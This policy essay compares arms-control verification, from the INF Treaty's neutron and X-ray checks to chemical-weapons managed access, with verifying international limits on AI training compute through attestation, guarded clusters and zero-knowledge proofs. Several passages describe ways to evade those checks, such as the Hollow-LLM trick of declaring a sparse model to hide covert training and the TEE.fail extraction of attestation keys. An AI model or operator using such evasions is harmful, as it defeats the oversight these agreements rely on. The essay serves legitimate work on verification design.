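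Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and nobody could hide one in a dockyard. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors, since a factory could switch from civilian planes to bombers, but Britain refused to admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman cite a 1932 memorandum that shows the Admiralty feared inspectors would find its stocks of war material dangerously low. A state that had fallen behind in AI might refuse to let a verifier count its working chips for the same reason.

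According to an article in War on the Rocks, an American security magazine, a verifier checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries, so the trade-off matters. But their research doesn't prove that it was decisive in every case. France, for example, wanted Germany to remain weaker than itself, and no inspection procedure could have resolved that disagreement.

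### Where compute falls

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, examined why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They classify each technology by how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and industry use it. Wide use matters because an inspector who examines a common technology can also learn about other systems that depend on it.

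| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: states agreed on limits and checked them by satellite | Warships, tanks and aircraft: states relied on intelligence or on tightly restricted visits |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: states accepted intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since the 1970s and modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

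Nuclear plants are hard to judge from outside, but an inspector in one learns little about the country's army. Inspecting a satellite can reveal more sensitive information. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. Only close inspection could have settled such doubts, and the Reagan administration later told Congress that the information inspectors would learn posed an unacceptable risk.

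Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the same category as satellites and drones. That seems right for military AI software, whose purpose is hidden in its code, but too pessimistic for a cap on chips. War on the Rocks places computing clusters between missile silos and biotechnology, because they are large industrial sites but may serve researchers, customers and intelligence agencies at once. A verifier can mostly ignore those uses if it only counts chips, but not if it checks workloads.

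Governments could reduce the problem by keeping secret work in separate buildings. *Verification for International AI Governance* recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. It also assumes that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a future treaty might have to cover this work too.

### One warhead or three

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Early in the talks, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. American officials later realised they couldn't accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American stealth technology and factories. The negotiators settled for narrower checks, including one designed to tell two similar missiles apart.

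The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but allowed the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with one. According to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, the two missiles had identical first stages. FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains that the Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases to SS-25 bases, and that American negotiators feared a sealed SS-25 canister could contain an SS-20.

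Warheads emit neutrons that pass through a missile's canister, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. In the summer of 1989 an American team visited one base for each of the two missile types to record their patterns. The team measured two missiles of each type in their canisters, then chose one canister of each type for the Soviet side to open so the team could confirm what was inside. The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which the two governments concluded that December, describes the procedure.

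At later inspections, the team measured each canister at up to fourteen agreed points and compared the results with the SS-25 pattern. The inspectors took two readings at each point, and a third if the first two differed by more than 30%. If every result was within 50% of the SS-25 figure, the missile passed. Otherwise the Soviet side had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister to be opened on each visit, whatever the readings, so forging a neutron pattern would still have been risky.

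A tolerance of 50% is very wide, but it was enough because the two missiles differed so much. The inspectors learned how many neutrons reached a few points outside the canister, which reveals little about how a warhead works. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, an abstract from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, notes that no other verification provision in the treaty dealt with the weapons' nuclear components.

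### An X-ray with the middle missing

The inspectors also had to watch the factory at Votkinsk, which had produced both missiles (The Moscow Times, 2012). They stayed at the gate and measured what came out. Railcars shorter than 14 metres could leave without further checks, because they were too short to carry an SS-20. If a longer railcar carried a missile, the Americans could X-ray part of the missile inside its canister.

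The negotiators specified the limits of that image to the centimetre. It covered the missile's second stage, which was 307 cm long, plus 25 cm at one end and 7 cm at the other. It showed only the upper and lower edges, leaving out a 139 cm wide band along the middle. Inspectors could therefore measure the stage without seeing the inside of the motor.

The Soviet side could check and enforce these limits itself. It could shield the rest of the missile, measure the beam's strength with its own instruments and place detectors on the railcar to show where the rays had fallen. If the image covered too much, the American inspectors had to erase it in front of their hosts and start again.

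A War on the Rocks article calls a similar requirement for AI "filterability", meaning that the inspected party should be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. The article considers it unproven that this can be done for AI computing against a hostile state. It also warns that better AI could later extract secrets from data that look harmless today. The Votkinsk rules suggest a remedy, which is to delete on site any data the verifier doesn't need.

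Inspectors' equipment can also collect secrets. The INF rules let the inspected side turn away any device that could do something unrelated to the treaty. The 1991 START treaty on long-range weapons went further. Before the first inspection with radiation detectors, the inspecting side had to give the other side one of each model to examine or buy, according to the US State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*. Sandia Lab News reports that START and New START inspectors used the type of detector Sandia had designed for the INF Treaty, this time to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were.

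These protections made verification less thorough. The Americans could permanently monitor only one Soviet missile factory, and they knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations elsewhere. If the X-ray machine broke down and the inspectors couldn't repair it within four hours, the railcar could normally leave without a scan. Both governments accepted the remaining risk, partly because their view of the secrets had changed. Coe and Vaynman found that Soviet leaders had come to suspect their generals of opposing inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

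Help Net Security argues that AI has no equivalent of the neutron signal, because nothing outside a model shows how it will behave. This is a good objection to a treaty on the behaviour of military AI, but it matters less for a compute limit. The same article suggests starting with compute because its use leaves a measurable footprint.

### Managed access in chemical plants

Inspectors under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention have to enter a plant to find out what it produces. The Convention therefore regulates what they may see and how the information is handled afterwards.

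Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex, the inspectorate, the OPCW, may request only the minimum information it needs and must classify confidential data by sensitivity. Its employees see only what their work requires, and they sign secrecy agreements that continue for five years after they leave. The Director-General must investigate a suspected leak, can discipline the person responsible and, in a serious case, can lift that person's immunity from prosecution. A special commission settles disputes between a member state and the organisation over a breach. But the OPCW itself isn't liable for leaks by its staff, so a company can expect little compensation under the Annex for a lost trade secret.

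What inspectors may see during a challenge inspection, which one state demands because it suspects another, depends on managed access. The host negotiates how much of each place it will show. It may:

- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment or displays
- log off computers
- limit chemical analysis to the presence or absence of listed chemicals and their residues
- let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them
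- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to prove in some other way that what it conceals is unrelated to chemical weapons. For instance, it might lift one corner of the cover on a machine or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

The Convention also requires that the host get at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. The two sides may then argue about the site's boundary, but the host must let the team inside within 108 hours of its arrival. The inspection can last 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees. Meanwhile, the inspectors can watch the exits to prevent anyone from removing evidence.

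A data centre could copy most of these measures. Its staff could cover screens and let inspectors choose racks at random. The delay before inspection would be a much bigger problem, because chemical residues can survive for days but a company can wipe a chip's memory in minutes without anything leaving the site. During a 108-hour delay, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could also perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Managed access would therefore work only if the verifier held hashes of the records before the inspection.

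The United States added its own protections. The 1998 law implementing the Convention lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, although the Convention itself gives no right to refuse a challenge inspection. American rules also forbid sending samples abroad for analysis. If a site's owner doesn't consent to a challenge inspection, the government must obtain a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause.

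The warrant requirement follows from the American constitution, and a compute treaty would need a similar rule for privately owned data centres. The president's veto is more damaging, because if every member claimed one, a state that was hiding something could keep inspectors out by citing national security. The ban on exporting samples is also a bad precedent for AI, because trusted clusters in several countries could check a computation only if the host let the records leave, at least in encrypted form.

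### Machines that give only one answer

To prove that a container holds a nuclear warhead, the owner has to let inspectors measure it, but a detailed measurement would reveal the warhead's design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, analyses it internally and displays only a result such as a green or red light. American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002. Their tests checked whether an object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount.

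The warhead's owner fears that the measuring device secretly stores the data, while the inspector fears that the owner has rigged it to show a pass. One answer is to build several identical devices and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which ones to take apart. The inspector can't take home the device that measured the warhead, because it may still contain secrets.

Showing that an object isn't a warhead is easier than showing that it is one, because the measurement contains no weapons secrets. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, tested this at a former military site in Switzerland (*Menzingen Verification Experiment*, 2023). It imagined a treaty that required states to remove nuclear weapons from storage sites at certain bases. Inspectors checked that the items there were non-nuclear, using equipment that displayed very little and stored no data. Verifying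 limits on compute is similarly easier when a group of chips is supposed to be switched off.

In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method for verifying warheads in which the detectors never record the secret. It is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The inspector compares a warhead with a reference that both sides accept as genuine.

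1. **Choose the reference.** The inspector picks a warhead at random from a deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to arm its own missiles with fakes. Both sides keep it under seal.
2. **Prepare the detectors.** The owner secretly prepares two sets of detectors that count neutrons by forming bubbles in a gel. Each detector starts with some bubbles already in it. Their number is an agreed total minus the number that a genuine warhead would add at that position.
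3. **Assign them at random.** The inspector decides which set goes behind the reference and which goes behind the warhead under test.
4. **Expose both objects.** A source sends the same quantity of neutrons through each object.
5. **Read the totals.** If the objects match, every detector shows the agreed total, apart from random variation.

Suppose the agreed total is 1,000 bubbles and a genuine warhead adds 400 at one position. The owner starts that detector with 600 bubbles. A genuine warhead brings it to about 1,000, and since every other detector also shows about 1,000, the inspector can't work out that the warhead added 400. A fake that lets more neutrons through might add 500 and bring the total to 1,100. Random variation is about 32, the square root of 1,000, so the inspector would notice the extra 100. The owner also has to randomise the starting numbers in the right way, or the size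 of the variation would reveal part of the secret.

An owner with a fake warhead could start one detector at 500 to match the fake. But there is a 50% chance that the inspector puts that set of detectors behind the reference, where the detector shows 900. The chance of escaping detection halves with every repetition, so after ten repetitions it is below 0.1%. An owner who cheats also loses the protection for the warhead's secrets, because the wrong totals reveal how the fake differs from the real warhead.

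The method proves only that two objects match. If the reference is a fake, identical fakes will pass, so the method depends on having a genuine reference. Researchers at Princeton tested the idea on small metal cubes in 2016, but no treaty uses it yet. New START used a much simpler method, in which the host covered the warheads on a missile and the inspectors counted the covered objects.

### Why chemical companies helped and drug companies resisted

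American chemical producers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because it restricts trade in listed chemicals with non-members. Their industry association estimated in 1997 that staying out of the treaty could cost American companies about $600 million a year in sales. The companies also didn't want the public to associate them with poison gas. They had joined the talks early and taken part in trial inspections, so before the diplomats settled the rules, the companies could say which parts of a plant needed protection.

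The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but provides for no inspections. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add them. By spring 2001 the chairman had produced a draft of about 200 pages that called for declarations of relevant sites, visits to randomly selected ones, and investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that further changes to the text wouldn't help.

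Commercial secrecy was one of its reasons. The American drug industry would accept investigations under strict conditions but opposed routine visits. It had more to fear than the chemical industry because a drug company's most valuable possession may be a microbe that produces a drug. Someone who steals a few cells can grow more, whereas a sample of a chemical doesn't reveal the whole process for making it. AI developers are in a similar position because a copy of a model's weights is the finished product.

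Commercial secrecy probably wasn't the only reason the protocol failed. The draft let the host control access during visits, and European governments with large drug industries wanted to continue negotiating. American secrecy about biodefence appears to have mattered more. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported on secret American projects that studied germ weapons in order to defend against them. One team had built a small germ factory from commercially available parts, and another had tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Declarations and visits might have exposed such work, and other states could have called it a violation.

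Iran, China and several other countries also wanted the protocol to limit Western export controls on biological equipment, and the United States refused. Better inspections could not have resolved that dispute. A similar one could easily arise in negotiations over AI, because China might demand an end to American chip controls in exchange for admitting inspectors.

The United States also argued that the visits wouldn't catch a determined violator. If so, the protocol would have failed both of Coe and Vaynman's tests, since it would have exposed secrets without giving enough assurance. War on the Rocks blames "ordinary politics" for the failure, including all three disputes, but adds that the technology made the politics harder. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the building around it may contain unrelated trade secrets.

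### Iraq and the inspectors who spied

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with ranges above 150 km. UNSCOM also assisted the IAEA, which dealt with the nuclear programme. Many of UNSCOM's inspectors were on loan from governments. At the same time, the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

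The sites that mattered most for disarmament were also the most dangerous for Saddam to open. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him. Almost every visit that Iraq obstructed was to a site of this kind. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

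Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American officials mostly took its obstruction of inspections as proof that it still had weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. It is plausible that Iraq would have accepted the inspections, but doubtful that this would have prevented the war, because overthrowing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998 and full access might not have changed that.

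The INF Treaty gave the Soviet Union two protections that Iraq lacked under UNSCOM. Soviet officials could examine and reject the inspectors' equipment, and Soviet inspectors had the same rights in American facilities as American inspectors had in Soviet ones. Iraq was a defeated country under UN orders and had no such leverage. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had hidden eavesdropping devices in the equipment that UNSCOM used for remote monitoring.

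Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could in principle avoid the trade-off between verification and secrecy by telling each side only whether the other was complying. This depends heavily on keeping intelligence services out, as the inspections in Iraq showed. An AI inspectorate could have several countries examine its devices, but this wouldn't stop an inspector from reporting privately to their own government.

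When the Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, it made the inspectors UN employees instead of borrowing them from governments. The head of the new body, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return. His inspectors entered Iraq in November 2002 and visited presidential palaces. They had found no active weapons programme when they left in March 2003, just before the invasion.

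## Can developers prove compliance without revealing models, code or customer data?

The negotiators could leave the middle of the missile out of the X-ray at Votkinsk because the inspectors only needed to measure its edges. But a verifier of AI compute often needs to use the secret information itself. For example, somebody who reruns a reply that a company has logged has to load the company's model and give it the customer's message.

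### What has to stay secret, and from whom

Developers protect their model weights from competitors, foreign intelligence services and criminals, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without paying to train it. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes, which is too much to memorise but fits on one portable drive.

Training methods take up far less space. They include the code, the choice of data and the adjustments that keep a large run working. An engineer who reads the right page of a training log may remember enough to save a competitor months of experiments. The people best able to understand the log usually work for competitors or may do so later.

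The company has to protect customers' conversations from the verifier, and a zero-data-retention contract forbids it from keeping them at all. That conflicts with recomputation, because nobody can rerun a request that the company has deleted. The verifier could pick requests at random as they arrive, have them rerun within minutes and then let the company delete everything. The company must commit to each reply before it learns which requests the verifier has picked, or it could answer those honestly and cheat on the rest. Its contracts would also have to permit the short delay before deletion.

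Armed forces and intelligence agencies hide the content of their work from foreign governments and from most of the company's staff. Sometimes they also hide which data centre they use. Competitors, investors and other states would like to know the pace of a company's research, including how many experiments it runs and when its next large model will be ready. That pace is the hardest secret to keep, because any honest measurement of compute reveals part of it.

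Without extra protection, the main checks would expose the following.

| Check | Weights | Training methods | Conversations | Military work | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | No | No | No | Size and place of the cluster | Growth of the fleet |
| Power readings | No | Hints | No | Busy periods | Start and length of large runs |
| Hashes of network traffic | No | No | Volume only | Volume and timing | Volume and timing |
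| Memory snapshots | Yes | Yes, with the training records | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Recomputation | Yes | Yes, for training | Yes | Yes | For the sampled jobs |
| Audit of the job log | No | In part | Only if the auditor opens them | Possibly the customer's name | Yes |

Snapshots and recomputation provide the strongest evidence of what the chips did, but they also expose the most information. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to get the result of such a check without giving the verifier the data.

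### Chips that report their own software

The signed replies that chips give in location checks are a simple form of attestation. Chips can use the same secret key to sign reports about their software, if the manufacturer has signed a certificate that the key belongs to a genuine product.

1. When the server starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software before running it.
2. The verifier sends a random number, so that the operator can't replay an old report.
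3. The chip signs the number together with the hashes.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.

In confidential computing, the processor isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, so that even the server's owner can't read them. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that modern processors and some AI chips already have these features and can prove that nobody has tampered with the code.

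To verify a compute limit, the approved software could include a counter that adds up the operations in each job and signs only the total. The verifier would learn that a run used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP without seeing the model, the code or the data.

AI companies also have their own reasons to install this equipment. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to secure the company's model weights and its users' data, and the security firm Irregular published a white paper with Anthropic on the design and its risks. The equipment slows a busy server only slightly. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, cites a test on an H100 in which confidential computing reduced output by 2.9% when the chip handled 64 requests at once, and by 15.4% when it handled one.

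But both sides have to trust the chip's maker. Song points out that the guarantee depends on the maker's keys, on its firmware (the chip's built-in control software) and on the chip's resistance to attacks that extract secrets from its timing or power use. If the United States government obtained Nvidia's signing key, it could certify a rigged chip as genuine, and Chinese inspectors couldn't tell. American inspectors would have the same worry about a Huawei chip. Baker and colleagues want engineers to develop open-source designs for the security parts, then scan finished chips to check that the layout matches the design. They list both the designs and the scanning as unsolved problems, and chipmakers would still have to adopt the designs.

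A server's owner also has unlimited time to attack it physically. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which taps a server's memory using equipment that costs under $1,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD processors and showed that such keys also undermine Nvidia's confidential computing, which relies on those processors. A state that hosts thousands of servers could afford to do the same, so inspectors would have to seal or guard the servers.

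Even a genuine report identifies only the software, not what it is being used for. An operator can use the same approved training library for a permitted experiment or a forbidden training run. Baker and colleagues treat this as another open problem: even with trustworthy system software, the verifier must establish what the workload's code does and where the models and data are, though the operator may have disguised them. They add that owners may have to replace chips that lack secure features. The method Song describes doesn't cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, and Anthropic uses chips from both companies.

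Attestation is therefore more useful to a regulator checking a domestic company, since both probably trust the chipmaker already, than to two rival states.

### A guarded facility that releases only a result

If two parties have no manufacturer they both trust, they could build a small computing facility and guard it together, which Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. It serves the same purpose as the information barriers used in warhead verification, but with a computer instead of a radiation detector.

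1. **Buy at random.** Each side picks servers from ordinary commercial stock without telling the supplier what they are for. The two sides take some of them apart to look for hidden parts.
2. **Build and guard.** The facility stands in the inspected party's country, so the weights never leave it. Guards from both sides watch the entrance, and metal shielding blocks radio signals.
3. **Agree on the program.** Both sides read the source code of the checking program and confirm that the cluster runs exactly that version.
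4. **Load the evidence.** The inspected party brings in the weights and the selected records. The cluster confirms that they match the hashes the verifier already holds.
5. **Run the check.** The cluster repeats the work and displays "pass" or "fail".
6. **Clean up.** Both sides watch as the operators wipe the memory. Storage drives never leave the building intact.

The verifier can also mix in some deliberately false records that it prepared earlier. If the cluster passes them, somebody has rigged it.

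Such a cluster doesn't have to be large. With 1,000 chips, it could recheck 20 snapshot intervals of a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about the time the original run took on 100,000 chips. At $40,000 each, the 1,000 chips would cost $40 million, excluding the building and guards.

A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit of information. If the cluster checked 3,200 records and displayed a result for each, it would release at most 3,200 bits, while a 2-terabyte model contains 16 trillion. Rinberg writes that Anthropic uses the same reasoning to guard against theft by limiting uploads from its systems, since weights are far larger than the text a model produces.

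One-bit answers protect large secrets much better than small ones. If the verifier could choose its own questions, ten answers would identify one value out of 1,024, such as the number of layers in a model. The parties therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often the verifier may ask them. They also have to watch for signals in the timing of the answers or in the building's power use.

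Neither side has to trust a manufacturer completely, because a hidden back door is useless if it can't send anything out. But the facility holds copies of several valuable models in one building, which makes it an attractive target for spies. No one knows how well two hostile governments could run a data centre together, either. American inspectors stayed at the gate of a Soviet missile factory for years, but they had less to maintain than a cluster of 1,000 chips.

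### Proofs that need no trusted machine

A cryptographic proof removes the need for a trusted machine or a shared building. The inspected party runs a calculation on its own computers and produces a file that anyone can check without repeating the calculation.

The checking can be fast because it is easier to test an answer than to find it. AI models mostly multiply large tables of numbers, called matrices. Multiplying two matrices *A* and *B* with 10,000 rows and columns takes about 2 × 10¹² operations. To test a claimed result *C*, the verifier picks a random column of numbers *r* and checks whether

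> A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes about 6 × 10⁸ operations, over 3,000 times fewer. Proof systems use whole-number arithmetic in which every result is the remainder after division by a large prime. If each random number can take two billion values, a wrong *C* has at most a one in two billion chance of passing the test.

In this simple version, the verifier can see the matrices. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash, and then answers random questions about the calculation. Software adds random masks to the answers so that they reveal only whether the calculation is correct. The software also derives the questions from what the developer has already committed to, so the developer can't choose easy ones and the verifier doesn't have to be online.

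This requires a lot of extra work from the developer, because it has to commit to the intermediate values of the calculation as well as its result. According to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a 16,384-token text produces about 600 billion such values in a model with 32 billion parameters. The arithmetic also has to be exact, so most proof systems replace the model with a whole-number version to avoid rounding differences.

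### What FlashProve can do

Anthropic published the most prominent system of this kind, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built the prototype with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for any one token.

The developer spends about 39 minutes preparing the commitment, which covers roughly 16 million requests. A client downloads the 6.5 MB commitment once and a proof of about 19 MB for each 1,024-token request. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads. Producing one takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same text normally, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

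This overhead is measured against software that processes a prompt, which is faster than generating a reply. If generation takes three to five times as long per token, the overhead for replies would be closer to 15 to 30 times. Proving every request would still take far too much computation, but a verifier needs only a sample. One H100 proves about 110 tokens per second, so it could prove 3,200 requests of 1,024 tokens each in a little over eight hours.

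The technology has also improved quickly. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to an Anthropic figure reported by Infobae, while FlashProve needs about nine seconds. The startup Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens per second on another model but hasn't published its code. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable has announced $20 million in funding and says its system handles texts of up to 16,000 tokens.

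### What the proof leaves out

By default, FlashProve checks one token, the model's top choice after a given text. An optional setting checks every token in a stored reply against a looser standard. Solberg notes that the system doesn't check random sampling, which most commercial services use to vary their answers, and that it accepts a reply somebody has cut short as a complete one.

The proof also applies to the whole-number version of the model, which doesn't always pick the same words as the original. Solberg cites figures showing that the two versions disagree at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at the lower rate, fewer than one in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens would match throughout if disagreements were independent. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary software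 matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. A company would therefore have to use the whole-number model to serve customers or ask the verifier to accept the looser standard, which doesn't prove how the text was generated.

FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations contain, and works only with models that activate part of the network for each token. Anthropic warns that the time taken to produce a proof could leak information about the weights. The team wrote mathematical proofs of the protocol's security, but doesn't promise that the paper, the formally checked protocol and the working code all match. The customer must also get the commitment from someone who can vouch for the model, because a dishonest provider could publish a commitment to a cheaper model.

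FlashProve's largest gap for verifying a compute limit is that it doesn't measure compute. Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) suggests that regulators could use FlashProve to confirm that a company devotes capacity to inference instead of covert training. FlashProve could support such a check, but a valid proof, like a successful rerun, doesn't show what the other chips were doing or even how long the reply took.

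An attack called Hollow-LLM makes this worse. Song explains that a provider can commit to a model that looks large but needs little computation, because many of its weights are zero or have a simple pattern. A company could declare such a model, claim the chip-hours that a normal model of that size would need, and use the spare hours for training. Every proof would be valid, so the verifier would also need power readings and a separate test that the declared model needs the compute claimed for it.

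### Cheaper proofs and proofs of training

Other designs relax one requirement to improve on another. Sable covers a whole reply, including random sampling and where the model stops. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it proves a 4,096-token text in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6 cents. But it isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg warns that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Sable is meant for auditors of open models. Nobody would need such a proof inside a guarded facility, because a plain rerun costs much less.

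FlashProve-Next, which an independent researcher wrote, not Anthropic, proves randomly chosen parts of the calculation that the normal software performed, allowing for rounding. Its default tolerance is so wide that a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering the tolerance to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6. The full-model tests used models with at most 4 billion parameters.

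Song also identifies a leak that a treaty would have to address. If rounding makes the served reply differ from the whole-number model's reply, an honest company can't produce a proof. Whether this happens depends on hidden values inside the model, so an observer who sees enough failures learns something about those values.

Verifying a cap on training requires proofs about training, which researchers are developing. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), for example, presents a zero-knowledge proof of training for language models. If such proofs had FlashProve's overhead of at least 70 times, proving a whole 29-day run on the same chips would take over five years. A verifier could realistically ask for proofs of a few random steps, but would still have to establish that the company did no other training.

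### How the problem differs from warhead inspection

A thief can use a stolen model file as soon as it is loaded onto suitable chips, whereas someone who steals a warhead design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium and the factories to shape it. Because the thief takes only a copy, the owner may never notice the theft. A single failure of secrecy is therefore more damaging for an AI developer than for most states that admitted weapons inspectors.

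Digital evidence is much easier to filter, though. Inspectors can't make a harmless copy of a warhead, so any detailed measurement of it contains the secret. A data centre can copy its records exactly, remove customers' names from the copy, run an agreed test on it and release only the result. Either side can repeat the process to check for errors. A hash also identifies a file exactly, while the INF inspectors' neutron readings needed a wide tolerance.

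A model's commercial value also falls quickly as better models appear, whereas a warhead design can stay sensitive for decades. Inspectors could therefore reopen some old training records after two years with much less risk to the company. This would help them discover a long-running fraud, but it would be too late to stop a forbidden training run. Military work or customers' messages might also still be sensitive.

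### What narrow figures reveal in combination

A filter protects each piece of evidence separately. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the War on the Rocks article that calls for "filterability", argues that this isn't enough, because an adversary can combine the pieces. A series of attested totals may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of available chips and outages may show how reliable a country's computing base is. An adversary can learn more from such figures by combining them with power use, satellite images, job advertisements, research papers and hardware deliveries.

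Suppose a company reports its use of compute every two weeks. Research's share is 25%, rises to 65% for two reports and then returns to 25%. A competitor estimates from the company's power lines and cooling units that it has 500,000 H100-equivalents. The extra 40% corresponds to 200,000 chips for 28 days, or about 134 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, the chips performed roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The competitor has a fair estimate of the size of a new training run and knows that it has just ended.

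The auditor could keep the two-weekly figures private and publish only whether the company stayed below the limit. This would protect the company's schedule, but outsiders would have to rely entirely on the auditor. Verifiers may also need more detail. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya expects that it won't be enough to check only aggregate figures, such as a model's total training FLOP or the split between training and inference.

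Daley thinks improving one part of verification can make another worse. Better AI analysis helps a monitor find a forbidden run, but also lets it extract more secrets from permitted data. If the parties respond by sharing less, they become less certain about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that uncertainty to demand more access.

Some existing designs partly meet Daley's requirement that the inspected party can see what the monitors collected. Examples are network taps with an optical splitter and guarded facilities running a program that both sides can read. But Daley applies the requirement only to monitoring that the parties carry out together. A company can't filter what a satellite photographs or what a competitor learns from its job advertisements.

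Before signing an agreement, a government could test whether the proposed compliance reports would reveal secrets. It could give its own analysts the reports and public data, then ask them to reconstruct a company's research schedule. If the analysts succeeded, the negotiators could round the figures, delay their release or let fewer people see them.

### Contracts, liability and vetting

People still have to install the equipment, read project descriptions and investigate failed checks, and software can't filter what they remember. A contract can limit how an auditor uses the information and bar the auditor's staff from joining a competing developer for a year or two. Even a short ban would protect much of the value of training methods, because they go out of date quickly.

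Secrecy agreements also need exceptions. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes in which employees report violations to the verifier through a narrow, non-public channel. An employment contract that forbade such reports would hide violations as well as trade secrets. Customer contracts need a similar exception if the verifier is to rerun customers' requests before the company deletes them.

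The auditor can accept liability for leaks, but a developer's research costs billions of dollars, so a leak could cause more damage than a specialist firm could pay for. The parties could require insurance or set up a joint compensation fund. A fund would matter most under a treaty whose inspectors have immunity and whose inspectorate, like the OPCW, isn't liable for leaks by its inspectors. Liability gives auditors a good reason to be careful, but it won't deter a foreign intelligence service.

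Vetting can exclude people with debts, undisclosed employers or financial interests in a competitor. It is less effective against someone whose loyalties change later. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. Prosecutors said he copied confidential files to a personal account for about a year while he worked there.

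Vetting also doesn't reassure a rival state, as Iraq's experience with UNSCOM showed, because each government checks that its inspectors are loyal to itself. A treaty could instead divide the work so that nobody has access to both the code and the data, and require staff from both sides to be present whenever someone opens a protected record.

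## How much cheating could go unnoticed, and how sure must the parties be?

Each of these protections hides something from the verifier, so a small enough violation could always go undetected. The parties to a compute limit have to decide in advance how large a violation they need to catch, how soon, and with what probability. Nuclear inspectors already use numbers for all three.

### How nuclear inspectors set a goal

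IAEA inspectors plan around "significant quantities" of nuclear material, such as 8 kg of plutonium. The agency's safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device "cannot be excluded", after allowing for manufacturing losses.

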